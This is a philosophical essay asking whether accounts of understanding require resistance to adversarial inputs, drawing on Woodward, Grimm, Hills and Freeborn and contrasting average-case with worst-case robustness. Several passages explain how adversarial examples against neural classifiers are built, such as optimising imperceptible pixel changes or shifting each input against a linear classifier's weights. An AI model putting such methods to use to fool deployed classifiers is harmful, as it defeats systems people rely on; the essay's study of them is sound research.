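# Counterfactual Robustness as a Condition of Understanding: Do Philosophical Accounts Require Resistance to Adversarial Inputs?

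## The question: understanding, counterfactuals and adversarial inputs

*Counterfactual robustness* is the ability to keep getting things right when circumstances differ from the actual ones. Many philosophers tie understanding to something like this ability. For example, a person who understands an engine can tell what would happen if the fuel line clogged. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a harsher test. An *adversarial input* is one chosen or built to make a particular system err, although the right answer is clear to a competent judge. Neural networks that do very well on ordinary inputs often fail on adversarial ones, and some people conclude that the networks never understood the tasks they seemed to do so well. Whether that follows depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers developed their accounts of it mostly with people in mind.

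### Understanding and grasping

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly discuss two varieties of understanding. *Understanding why* concerns a particular fact. For example, someone understands why the house burned down if she grasps that faulty wiring caused the fire. *Objectual understanding* concerns a whole subject matter, such as politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* cites Stephen Grimm's suggestion that a subject matter is something like a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. The same entry leaves competence with words and their meanings outside mainstream epistemology. This is a problem here because much of the dispute about machines concerns language. Much of the rest concerns recognising objects in pictures, which is not obviously a case of understanding why.

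A *dependence relation* is a relation in which one thing varies because another does, as the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. A person who understands is supposed to *grasp* such relations, by which philosophers usually mean more than assenting to them. A student can accept on a teacher's authority that pressure rises as volume falls and still have no idea what to expect of a bicycle pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of good car mechanics, who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and anticipate how a change in one part will or won't change others. This involves *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened had something been different. The philosopher James Woodward explains grasping in terms of the ability to answer such what-if questions.

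Counterfactuals about engines and gases describe a change in the *target*, the thing to be understood, and the answer should change too if it depends on what changed. Adversarial inputs usually change the *presentation*, which is how the thing or the question reaches whoever is to understand it, and the answer should stay the same. For example, a photograph of a panda with faint noise added is still a photograph of a panda. So a demand for counterfactual competence about a subject does not, without further argument, imply a demand for resistance to doctored photographs.

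### From the discovery to the argument

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. Networks with different settings or different training images also misclassified many of the altered images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with first observing the phenomenon. But Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the date is that of the online copy; the paper came out in 2013), had attacked several widely used classifiers in a similar way, and Biggio and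 Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field back to even earlier work on the security of learning algorithms other than deep networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew a conclusion about understanding, or something close to it. They wrote that the results suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". Such a classifier is a Potemkin village that works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake at points that such data would hardly ever reach. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that findings of this kind made many researchers less enthusiastic about deep networks. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, count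 the brittleness of AI systems, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, among the key indicators that these systems lack understanding.

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A system understands something only if its performance on it is robust.
2. Adversarial inputs make the system err, so its performance is not robust.
3. Therefore the system does not understand.

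The argument is valid provided that "robust" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. *Natural variation* is the set of differences between inputs that nobody selected to cause an error, such as fog, blur, an odd camera angle or a regional accent. If step 1 is about natural variation, it is easy to believe, since nobody would say that a child knows what pandas are if she can pick them out only in one picture book. But step 2 is then irrelevant, because a system may cope with fog and blur and still fail on a doctored photograph. If step 1 is about adversarial inputs, step 2 is relevant and true of many systems, but step 1 is a strong thesis that needs its own defence. A reader who thinks of fog at step 1 and doctored photographs at step 2 will find the argument convincing only because "robust" has changed meaning.

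The slide is an easy one to make. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, remark that the popularity of adversarial research had often led people to treat "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as interchangeable. (In speech recognition the habit ran the other way, and street noise, background chatter and wind got more attention than adversarial audio.)

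Requiring success in "nearby" possibilities, as philosophers often do, does not help much either, because it is unclear which possibilities count as nearby. One thought in the Stanford entry is that a driver knows the traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right in close possible worlds. The doctored panda is very close to the original in pixel values, but the system was very unlikely to encounter it, since almost nobody would have come across it without searching.

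### Two measures of robustness

Machine-learning theorists have made the distinction exact. Let $h$ be the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $\delta$ a change to the input, and let the loss $\ell$ be 0 when the system answers correctly and 1 when it errs. The average-case error at $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big],$$

the expected error when $\delta$ comes at random from a stated probability distribution $r$. The worst-case error is

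$$\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y),$$

the largest error that any change in a stated set $\Delta$ can produce. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use both expressions and then average each of them over the inputs. *Average-case robustness* is accordingly a low rate of error over inputs from a stated distribution. *Worst-case robustness* is the absence of error on every input in a stated set, however rare.

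With this loss, the average-case error is the share of changes that cause a mistake, and the worst-case error is 1 if any change does. Worst-case robustness therefore implies average-case robustness, as long as $r$ produces only changes that $\Delta$ permits, but the converse is false. If one change among a trillion equally likely ones causes a mistake, the average-case error is practically zero and the worst-case error is 1. Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate standard that tolerates errors on a small share $\rho$ of the changes around each input, say 1%, and becomes stricter as $\rho$ shrinks. A requirement on understanding could in principle be set anywhere on that scale.

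The same definitions also apply to systems that read text, where the permitted changes are rewordings or attacks rather than small additions to pixel values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus the greatest risk over all admissible attacks. It distinguishes this from stability, which measures how little the outputs change when the input changes slightly. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "panda" to every input is perfectly stable.

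The two measures can be far apart. Suppose a classifier adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For one set of inputs, the total is 3 and "yes" is correct. Suppose we then change each input by 0.01.

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the changes mostly cancel. The typical shift in the total (its standard deviation) is $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3. To flip the answer, the random changes would have to lower the total by 3, more than nine standard deviations, which has a probability below one in $10^{19}$. If instead someone who knows the weights lowers every input with weight +1 and raises every input with weight −1, the total falls by $1000\times 0.01=10$, from 3 to −7, and the classifier answers "no". Changing just 301 of the inputs this way would be enough to flip the answer. The average-case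 error is therefore almost 0 and the worst-case error is 1, for the same classifier, starting input and size of change.

The ratio of the two shifts is about 32, the square root of 1,000, and it would rise to 1,000 with a million inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove the general version in *Robustness of classifiers*. For a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, a change in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the best-chosen change to flip the answer, and much the same holds for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also show that, for large $d$, an adversary who can search only within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can still flip the answer with a change about ten times the minimum.

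Real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues took a small network that reads handwritten digits and altered its training images. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made it misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

The example assumes, however, that "yes" is still the right answer after the change. If the true rule were the same sum the classifier uses, the right answer for the altered input would be "no", and the classifier would be correct. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for adversarial examples to exist, which is that the input lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. The example also shows only that a classifier can be very robust on average and have no robustness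 in the worst case. It does not explain why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes add up as they do here. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones.

### Part of understanding, or evidence of it

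Step 1 can also be read in two ways. On the *constitutive claim*, robustness is part of what understanding is, so a system without it lacks understanding by definition. On the *evidential claim*, a lack of robustness is a reason to doubt that a system understands. Similarly, a fever is a reason to suspect an infection without being part of what an infection is, and many infections occur without one. As it stands, the argument needs the constitutive claim to hold for adversarial inputs in particular. If only the evidential claim is true, step 3 must be weakened to something like "there is some reason to doubt that the system understands", and other evidence may outweigh that reason.

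People often treat a failure as evidence against understanding without relying on the constitutive claim. Mitchell and Krakauer describe BERT, an early language model that scored close to humans on a test of choosing which statement fits a given argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. That result counts against BERT because it showed how BERT had been getting its right answers. It is much less clear whether a doctored image of a panda shows anything comparable.

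The review *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) centres on the difference between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it. It imagines two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations, like a much simpler version of Ned Block's imagined machine, which mimics intelligence by retrieving stored answers. EQUATION computes $d=\tfrac12 g t^2$. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, while the table records real falls. Two imagined researchers, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, agree about every result but disagree about which system understands more. Dr Benchmark ranks LOOK-UP higher because he holds that the score at least partly constitutes understanding. Dr Decode holds that the score is only indirect evidence, and ranks EQUATION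 higher because of what is inside it.

Dr Decode's view reflects a family of *model-based* accounts, on which understanding is a matter of a system's internal representations, algorithms or other internal properties. On these accounts, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. *Ability-based* accounts locate understanding in what a system can do. They need not support Dr Benchmark's view, however, since they can count performance on new cases, and only EQUATION can answer for a time that is missing from the table. A familiar difficulty for model-based accounts is that most people would hesitate to say that someone who commonly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan found the law encoded in his brain. The difficulty for ability-based accounts is that observed performance can hide a competence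 that would appear under other conditions, or make a system look more able than it is. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the families.

The choice between a model-based and an ability-based account matters for step 1. Chen and colleagues point out that, on a model-based account, benchmark results can only be indirect evidence of the internal properties that matter. A failure on adversarial inputs is one more benchmark result, so a model-based theorist can accept the evidential claim. She has no obvious use for the constitutive claim unless she also requires the internal model to be effective in behaviour, as some definitions of a "world model" do, and she would then be adopting part of an ability-based account. An ability-based theorist can make robustness part of understanding, but only if the relevant ability includes coping with inputs designed to defeat it.

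Many benchmarks for large AI models already deliberately include adversarial, counterfactual or unusually combined cases that probably lie outside naturally occurring data. Chen and colleagues observe, without endorsing the practice, that researchers often treat failure on these cases as a failure of understanding. This practice groups counterfactual questions with adversarial inputs, but the argument has to distinguish them because a counterfactual question changes the target, while an adversarial input usually leaves it unchanged.

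Suppose a hostile examiner sets the questions for LOOK-UP and EQUATION. LOOK-UP fails when she picks a time that its table lacks, and EQUATION fails when she asks about a fall long enough for air friction to matter. Over the set of all falls, both systems therefore have a worst-case error of 1, so this measure misses the difference that made EQUATION look like the one that understands. An average over new short falls does capture that difference. A defender of the worst-case requirement could restrict the permitted set to falls in a vacuum, where EQUATION always succeeds and LOOK-UP still does not. That reply seems fair, but it requires someone to decide which cases count before applying the test, and that decision draws on a view of what falling bodies are like. Chen and colleagues leave open the related question of whether ability-based tests already rest on assumptions of the model-based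 kind if evaluators must first specify which features are relevant and which changes should leave the answer unchanged.

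## Accounts that define understanding by grasp of dependence relations

Many philosophers hold that to understand something is to grasp dependence relations. Whether this view requires resistance to adversarial inputs depends on which changes count and whether a person must cope with all of them or only some.

### Interventions and invariance

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a causal explanation describes how one variable would change if another were changed. For example, the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, helps explain why a heated gas in a rigid container reached its final pressure, because the law also gives the pressure the gas would have reached at another temperature or in a larger container.

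Not every true what-if statement is an explanation, however. Suppose that changes in atmospheric pressure cause both storms and the movements of a barometer. In one sense, a storm would come if the barometer were falling, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Woodward's test is to imagine someone fixing the dial at readings chosen by a random number generator. This wouldn't affect whether storms occur, whereas heating a gas does change its pressure.

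Nailing down the dial is an *intervention*, which is an idealised experimental manipulation. Suppose a generalization $G$ claims that changes in $X$ produce changes in $Y$. For a process $I$ to be an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$, Woodward requires four things:

- $I$ changes the value of $X$, and the change in $X$ is entirely due to $I$.
- According to $G$, this change in $X$ should change $Y$.
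- $I$ changes $Y$, if at all, only through $X$.
- $I$ has no correlation with other causes of $Y$, apart from those on the route from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

A drug trial shows why the last two conditions matter. If patients learn they are getting the drug and recover because this makes them hopeful, the treatment has affected recovery by a route other than the drug. If the treated patients were healthier to begin with, the treatment is correlated with another cause of recovery. A natural process that meets the four conditions also counts, so no human has to be involved.

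A generalization is *invariant* if it would still hold when other things change. Woodward separates changes in background conditions from changes in the variables that the generalization mentions. Newton's law of gravitation would survive a change in the colour of the masses or in the Dow Jones average, as well as a wide range of changes in the masses themselves and the distance between them. A generalization can easily survive background changes. In Woodward's example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes, and this would still be true if Mars were somewhere else. But slipping a penny into the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime, so the generalization fails under interventions on its own variables and explains nothing.

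Woodward says that an explanatory generalization need not hold under all such interventions. He counts a generalization as invariant if interventions on its variables make sense and it holds under at least some of them. The set of changes under which it holds is its domain of invariance, which can be large or small. His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) uses the same logical form to define a direct cause. As Marcellesi quotes the definition, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if and only if there is a possible intervention on $X$ that will change $Y$ or its probability while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. One possible intervention is enough, and it need not be carried out. Greater invariance still makes for a better explanation. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, a review of the book, credits Woodward with arguing persuasively that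 the explanatory value of a set of equations depends crucially on how invariant the relationships are.

Woodward requires a generalization to be invariant under only some interventions, which fits poorly with a worst-case standard. But these are interventions on things like gases, and invariance is a property of the generalization. The gas law would be just as invariant if nobody had ever learned it. Woodward's definitions therefore describe what a person who understands must grasp, but leave open how firmly she must grasp it. Someone could consistently hold that the gas law need only work over a limited range and that a person who understands it must never make a mistake within that range.

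### Sensitive causes and far-fetched possibilities

Woodward later examined background changes more closely in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006). In the main example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. The bottle would still have shattered if it had stood ten feet to the right and the rock had struck it there, or if the wind had been slightly stronger, so the claim that her throw caused the shattering is *insensitive*. In a second case, Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depended on the scratching, but would not have done so without Billy or his promise, so the claim that the scratching caused the shattering is highly *sensitive*.

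To judge how sensitive a claim is, Woodward considers neighbourhoods of possible changes in which the cause still occurs, and asks in how many of them the effect would still follow. He allows in passing that the count might cover only the neighbourhoods that don't depart too far from actuality, or only the most relevant or important ones. Either restriction could give far-fetched background changes little weight. He leaves open whether a very sensitive relationship is not causal, is causal but misleading to mention, or makes a shallow explanation. He claims only that people see such cases as different from ordinary causation, partly because of their sensitivity.

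Woodward is writing about causes, not minds, but one can also ask how sensitive the causal relationship is between a picture of a panda and a classifier's answer "panda". If the size of a departure from the actual circumstances decides whether it counts, a failure caused by faint noise counts heavily. If relevance decides, somebody has to say what the change must be relevant to. So the classifier can't be excused merely because far-fetched possibilities don't matter. Even if the relationship is sensitive, Woodward's discussion supports at most the conclusion that the classifier's success is an unusual or inferior case. Showing that the success isn't understanding would take a further argument.

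### Grasping a cause

To get from the gas to the person, we need an account of grasping. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, defends the traditional view that understanding why something happened is knowing its cause. The view faces an objection from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines a young boy whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells the boy that faulty wiring was responsible, and the boy believes him. He seems to know the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down. (Alison Hills makes a similar objection about moral reasons, based on what the person would be unable to do.)

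Grimm replies that the objection assumes that knowing a cause means knowing a proposition of the form "$p$ because of $q$". He compares this with arithmetic, where someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293 but doesn't grasp for herself that these two numbers could not have had any other sum. Telling her that the sum is necessary doesn't help, since she can take that on trust too. Grimm suggests that "knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting a causal proposition from a good source, which is all the boy does, or grasping how the things themselves are related.

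This idea of knowledge is demanding, but it demands contact with possibilities in the world. Grimm describes the mind's eye as taking in "how certain changes will lead, or fail to lead, to other changes", meaning changes in wiring and fires, or in numbers and sums. His comparison with eyesight doesn't obviously support a demand for robust performance either. Someone who looks at a mountain on a clear day sees it, even if fog would have hidden it an hour later.

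Grimm imagines someone in a café who sees a knee bump a table and a cup spill, but is so absorbed in gossip at the next table that he never connects the two. He lacks understanding because distraction kept him from making the connection. His case differs from that of a person who has made the connection and is later muddled by a confusing question about it, so the example doesn't show that understanding requires resistance to such confusion.

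Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski rely less on inner acts of seeing and define understanding a phenomenon as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it. This makes the wording of questions harder to ignore, because people draw inferences in response to particular questions. Still, the dependence relation in the world determines whether an inference is correct. The account implies that a student who understands gases can work out what happens when the volume halves, but it doesn't specify how many different wordings of the question she must be able to handle.

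### A halved volume and an added sentence

Suppose 2 litres of gas are at a pressure of 100 kilopascals, and a student has to say what the pressure will be if the volume halves while the temperature and the amount of gas stay the same. By the gas law, the answer is 200 kilopascals. Two changes to the exercise look equally harmless on paper:

| Change | What it alters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
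| The volume shrinks to a quarter instead of a half | The target | Changes to 400 kilopascals |
| The examiner adds "The technician's sister lives in Lisbon" | The presentation | Stays at 200 kilopascals |

A student can have either the ability to work out how a gas's pressure depends on its volume and temperature or the ability to ignore irrelevant information without having the other. Suppose one student works out the right pressure for any volume or temperature but panics when a question includes an irrelevant fact. Another ignores irrelevant facts but has learned to say that the pressure doubles whenever a gas is compressed, even when its volume shrinks to a quarter. On any account that defines understanding by grasp of dependence relations, the first student has by far the better claim to understand gases.

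In machine learning, there is a formal version of the requirement that the student who panics fails to meet. Victor Veitch and colleagues defined it in 2021 under the name *counterfactual invariance*. Let $X$ be the input, let $Z$ be some factor that should make no difference, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

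$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

with probability one, for all values $z$ and $z'$. Here $Z$ could be the presence or absence of the sentence about the technician's sister.

Counterfactual invariance is easy to confuse with Woodward's notion of invariance. When Woodward calls the gas law invariant, he means that the relation between pressure and volume stays the same while the pressure itself changes. Counterfactual invariance means that the answer stays the same. A student whose answers were invariant to changes in volume would say "200" however far the gas was compressed, and would not understand how pressure depends on volume.

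The definition can express a severe standard. If $Z$ is the faint noise that someone might add to a photograph, then "for all values" includes the noise an adversary would choose. But the definition applies only after someone specifies $Z$, and it does not include a rule for choosing $Z$.

### The missing premise about grasping

A defender of the argument from adversarial inputs can get some robustness to presentation from these accounts. Suppose the examiner's extra sentence says that the container is blue. One legitimate what-if question is what the pressure would have been if the container had been red, and the answer is that it would have been the same. Woodward also expects an explanation to distinguish relevant factors from irrelevant ones. He borrows an example from Wesley Salmon, in which Mr Jones's failure to get pregnant is supposedly explained by his taking birth control pills.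 The explanation fails because stopping the pills would make no difference. So if the sentence about the blue container changes a student's answer because she thinks that colour affects pressure, she has made a mistake about gases, and the accounts already count it against her.

But she might have answered wrongly because she lost her place. Her error is then about the question and not about gases. A spelling mistake or a faint pattern of noise in a photograph isn't even a claim about the target, so there is no corresponding what-if question for her to get wrong. For these changes, the defender needs a separate premise about grasping. It might go like this:

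1. To understand why the pressure rose, one must grasp how pressure depends on volume.
2. Whoever grasps this answers what-if questions about it correctly, however the questions reach her.
3. So whoever understands why the pressure rose is robust to changes in presentation, including adversarial ones.

None of the accounts above contains step 2, and nobody could satisfy it as it stands, since a question might be in a language they can't read. The natural fix is to require correct answers only when they can follow the question, but this depends on who decides what counts as following it. Part of the definition of an adversarial input, such as a doctored photograph, is that it is clear to a person, though it is evidently not clear to the network. If the standard is what the system itself can follow, a defender of the network can attribute every failure to its not having followed the input,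 and step 2 rules out almost nothing. If the standard is what a competent human judge can follow, step 2 is a real constraint, but it makes the peculiarities of human perception part of what it is to grasp a relation between pressure and volume, which needs a separate argument.

A weaker version has some merit. On Grimm's account, a person grasps the things themselves, so it would be strange if her grasp depended on how a question was worded. If a student can answer only when the question matches a sentence in her textbook, we should suspect that she has memorised the sentence. This is a good reason to vary the wording of a test. But it only supports treating fragility as evidence about what she grasped, and that evidence is strongest when her failures follow a pattern that memorising would explain.

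### Freeborn's systematic understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, comes much closer to making robustness to presentation a condition of understanding. He is looking for a deliberately thin notion that can apply to machines as well as people. He doesn't claim to analyse the ordinary concept. Let $S$ be the agent, $T$ the system it is trying to understand, and $p$ some property of $T$. On his account, $S$ has *systematic understanding* of $p$ to the extent that it meets four criteria:

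- $S$ contains a part, $M$, that functions as an adequate model of some aspect of $T$.
- $M$ systematically tracks $p$ without memorising it.
- *Bridge principles* connect the terms of $M$ to those of $T$.
- $S$ can use $M$ to derive $p$, at least approximately.

One of Freeborn's examples is a physics student studying a sample of decaying barium. Her model is the equation $dN/dt=-\lambda N$, which says that the number of nuclei falls at a rate proportional to the number remaining. The bridge principles identify $t$ with time in the laboratory and $N$ with the expected number of undecayed nuclei, and they fix $\lambda$ by measurement or from published tables. She can then derive how many nuclei will be left at any time. For a neural network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a scene into pixel values and the rule that picks the label with the highest score. Freeborn counts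 these principles as part of the agent, so the agent that understands is often the whole working pipeline.

The words "without memorising it" in the second criterion bring in robustness. Freeborn explains memorising partly in terms of compression. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ if

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)<L(D),$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest adequate description in bits. In other words, stating the rule and then whatever the rule leaves out must take less space than listing the data. Take addition modulo 113, in which one adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The rule fits in a line. Freeborn trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 60% of the pairs. It soon answered those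 pairs almost perfectly while doing badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose sharply to nearly the same level. Freeborn takes this as a move from partial memorising to a model of the rule.

Compression isn't enough, however, since a system can also compress its data by relying on a superficial clue, such as the usual background of a photograph. Freeborn therefore adds a test of stability. Let $\omega$ be a situation in the target system, and let $\hat p(S,\omega)$ be what the system predicts about $p$ in that situation. Let $\Pi$ be a family of perturbations that alter features irrelevant to $p$ while preserving the structure that determines it. A system that hasn't merely memorised must then show some degree of stability:

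$$\hat p(S,\omega)\approx\hat p(S,\pi(\omega))$$

for all $\omega$ in the intended domain and all $\pi$ in $\Pi$. In image classification, $\Pi$ might include changes of lighting or background.

This looks like a worst-case requirement, because it covers every perturbation in the family. Freeborn calls it a necessary condition for non-memorisation, which is one of his criteria for understanding, so robustness across $\Pi$ appears to be part of what understanding is. However, the phrase "some degree of stability" softens the requirement, and how strict it is also depends on which perturbations $\Pi$ includes.

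Not all adversarial images fit the formula, in which $\pi$ alters the situation $\omega$ and the bridge principles stay fixed. Sticking a patterned label on a road sign alters the situation, but editing the pixel values after the camera has recorded the image does not, and the edited values may not correspond to any scene the camera could have recorded. Freeborn's prose is broader than his formula, since he writes that predictions should also survive changes in presentation, such as a different but equivalent encoding or measuring setup. Whether a file edited to deceive a particular network counts as an "equivalent encoding" is more or less the question at issue.

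Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* leaves room for fragile networks to understand something. It holds that deep learning systems are well suited to acquiring some real understanding, but that this understanding is typically fragmented. Networks tend to use internal variables that don't match the natural variables of the subject, and to combine many local rules where a scientist would look for a few general principles. They also pick up clues that are reliable only in the training data, and mix together factors that would be more useful if kept separate.

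The part of the hypothesis closest to adversarial inputs is what Freeborn calls *local fracturing*. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at the edges, like a many-sided approximation to a curved surface. Each piece may be reliable in its own region, but a small, innocent-looking change can move an input across an edge to a piece that behaves quite differently. This may explain some adversarial failures, but it can't explain all of them. The classifier in the earlier example, which added up 1,000 inputs, computed its score with a single flat piece, and an adversary could still flip its answer with tiny changes.

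### Who decides which perturbations are relevant

A network that fails on every doctored photograph may still pass Freeborn's test if $\Pi$ contains only changes of lighting and background, but it fails the test if $\Pi$ contains all small changes to pixel values. Freeborn says in a footnote that what counts as preserving the relevant structure is "necessarily interest-relative", and that the bridge principles must specify it. He also requires the bridge principles to be fixed when the system goes into use, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to rationalise a success. The same rule should also stop a critic from adding a new kind of perturbation to $\Pi$, such as an adversarial one, just because the network failed on it.

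This has the odd consequence that whether a system understands its task could depend on where it is used. Suppose a zoo uses a classifier to sort visitors' photographs, and a website uses an identical one to catch banned images that people have disguised. The website routinely has to handle disguised images, which are irrelevant to the zoo. The classifier could then count as understanding its task at the zoo but not on the website. Freeborn can probably accept this, because he measures a model's adequacy by the purposes for which the agent will use it and says he isn't trying to identify a natural kind. Someone who thinks that understanding is a fact about the system alone has less reason to accept his test.

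Research on how people judge causes gives some reason to doubt that we can avoid the problem by leaving out changes that almost never happen. Josh Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, describes Samantha, who has genes for dark skin and lives in a racist society that denies her an education, so she never learns to read. In that society, changing her genes would have changed whether she could read. Yet most people are reluctant to say that her genes caused her illiteracy, because the connection would vanish if the society weren't racist. They are reluctant even if they think it extremely improbable that the society would be free of racism.

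Knobe reports that the probability of someone's thinking of a possibility $x$ is approximately proportional to

$$F(x)\,e^{V(x)/t},$$

where $F(x)$ is how frequent the person believes $x$ to be, $V(x)$ is how valuable she thinks it would be, and $t$ is a parameter that controls how much value matters. Suppose she believes that societies like Samantha's are racist 99% of the time. She will still think of the non-racist possibility as often as the racist one if its advantage in value is about 4.6 times $t$, since $e^{4.6}$ is roughly 99.

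Woodward agrees in his reply that probability doesn't settle which background changes people attend to, and that moral norms play a part. He adds that the conventions of a scientific discipline can matter too. But he insists that values affect only the choice of changes, and that whether the causal relation would survive a given change is an objective matter.

The same division helps with Freeborn's $\Pi$. Whether a given network withstands a given set of pixel changes is a matter of fact on which people with different interests can agree. They may still disagree about whether those changes should count towards understanding, and psychological findings about which possibilities come to mind don't settle who is right. The findings do undermine one reason for dismissing adversarial inputs, which is that such rare possibilities don't affect anyone's judgments about dependence.

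### Robustness as a matter of degree

A defender of machine understanding can accept most of this and reply, as Freeborn does, that robustness determines how much a system understands, not whether it understands at all. On his view, understanding increases with the compression a system achieves and with the range of perturbations across which its predictions stay stable. Pure memorising is at the bottom of the scale, and most real systems are somewhere in the middle. A network that fails on doctored images would then understand less than it might have, but its failure wouldn't show that it doesn't understand.

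The history of astronomy makes the idea attractive. Tycho Brahe could say where Mars had been and estimate its positions between observations, which Freeborn counts as a very limited understanding. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton showed that the ellipse follows from an inverse-square force, and Gauss related the inverse square to the way a field spreads out in three dimensions. Each understood more than the one before, but Newton's greater understanding doesn't mean that Kepler understood nothing. Everyday skills have limits too. Freeborn observes that a physicist who can catch a ball thrown a little faster or slower than usual would probably miss it on the moon. We don't normally conclude from this that she has no grasp of how balls move.

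However, all of these examples concern the range of dependence relations in the target. Newton understood the planets better than Kepler because he could say more about what forces do to moving bodies. If Kepler had been able to read Brahe's tables by candlelight and Newton hadn't, nobody would rank Kepler's understanding higher for it. The examples therefore support a link between depth of understanding and the range of dependence relations someone can handle, but not between depth and the range of presentations they can handle. The reply depends on that second link to show that failures on doctored images lower the degree of understanding.

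The link is more plausible for recognition. Freeborn suggests that a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats understands something about what makes a dog a dog. The child's competence is hard to separate from the ability to cope with different views, coats and lighting, so handling a wider range of presentations seems to show a deeper grasp. The case for counting performance on adversarial inputs towards understanding is therefore stronger for a classifier that labels pandas than for a system that answers questions about gases.

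Even for recognition, we can't always rank networks by which one handles the wider range of changes. Suppose one network copes with every change of lighting but fails on some tiny changes to pixel values, while another copes with all the tiny changes but fails at dusk. Neither range contains the other, so to say which network understands more, we have to decide how much each kind of failure counts against understanding. If we weight failures by how often they occur naturally, the network that fails on tiny pixel changes loses almost no credit. If a single failure forfeits all credit for that kind of change, it loses as much credit as the network that fails at dusk.

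## Accounts that define understanding as an ability: which conditions count as a fair test

Many philosophers say that to grasp something is to have certain abilities. Every ability has limits. A good swimmer can't swim in chains, but this doesn't show that she can't swim. An account that defines understanding as an ability therefore has to state, or at least assume, the conditions in which a person must succeed. If those conditions include inputs designed to make the person fail, adversarial failures show a lack of understanding; otherwise, they may show only that the test was unfair.

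### Hills's six abilities

The best-known list comes from Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose that $q$ is the reason why $p$. A person who understands why $p$ believes that $p$ and that $q$ is why, and in the right sort of circumstances she can:

1. follow an explanation of why $p$ that someone else gives her;
2. explain why $p$ in her own words;
3. conclude from the information that $q$ that $p$ is true, or probably true;
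4. draw the matching conclusion $p'$ from $q'$, where $p'$ and $q'$ are similar to $p$ and $q$ but not identical to them;
5. give $q$ as the explanation when she learns that $p$;
6. give $q'$ as the explanation when she learns that $p'$.

If $p is the proposition that the pressure of a gas doubled, and $q$ the proposition that its volume halved at a constant temperature, the fourth ability includes working out that the pressure would have tripled if the volume had shrunk to a third. The boy who trusts the fire chief about the faulty wiring has the right beliefs but lacks most of the abilities.

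None of the six abilities includes doing these things against opposition. The fourth and sixth look most like robustness, but they concern changes in the target. The whole list is restricted to the right sort of circumstances, which the list doesn't specify. Suppose a sophist talks a student out of the correct explanation of the pressure. She no longer believes that $q$ is why $p$, so by Hills's definition she no longer understands. But she did understand before he persuaded her, and nothing on the list required her to be able to resist him.

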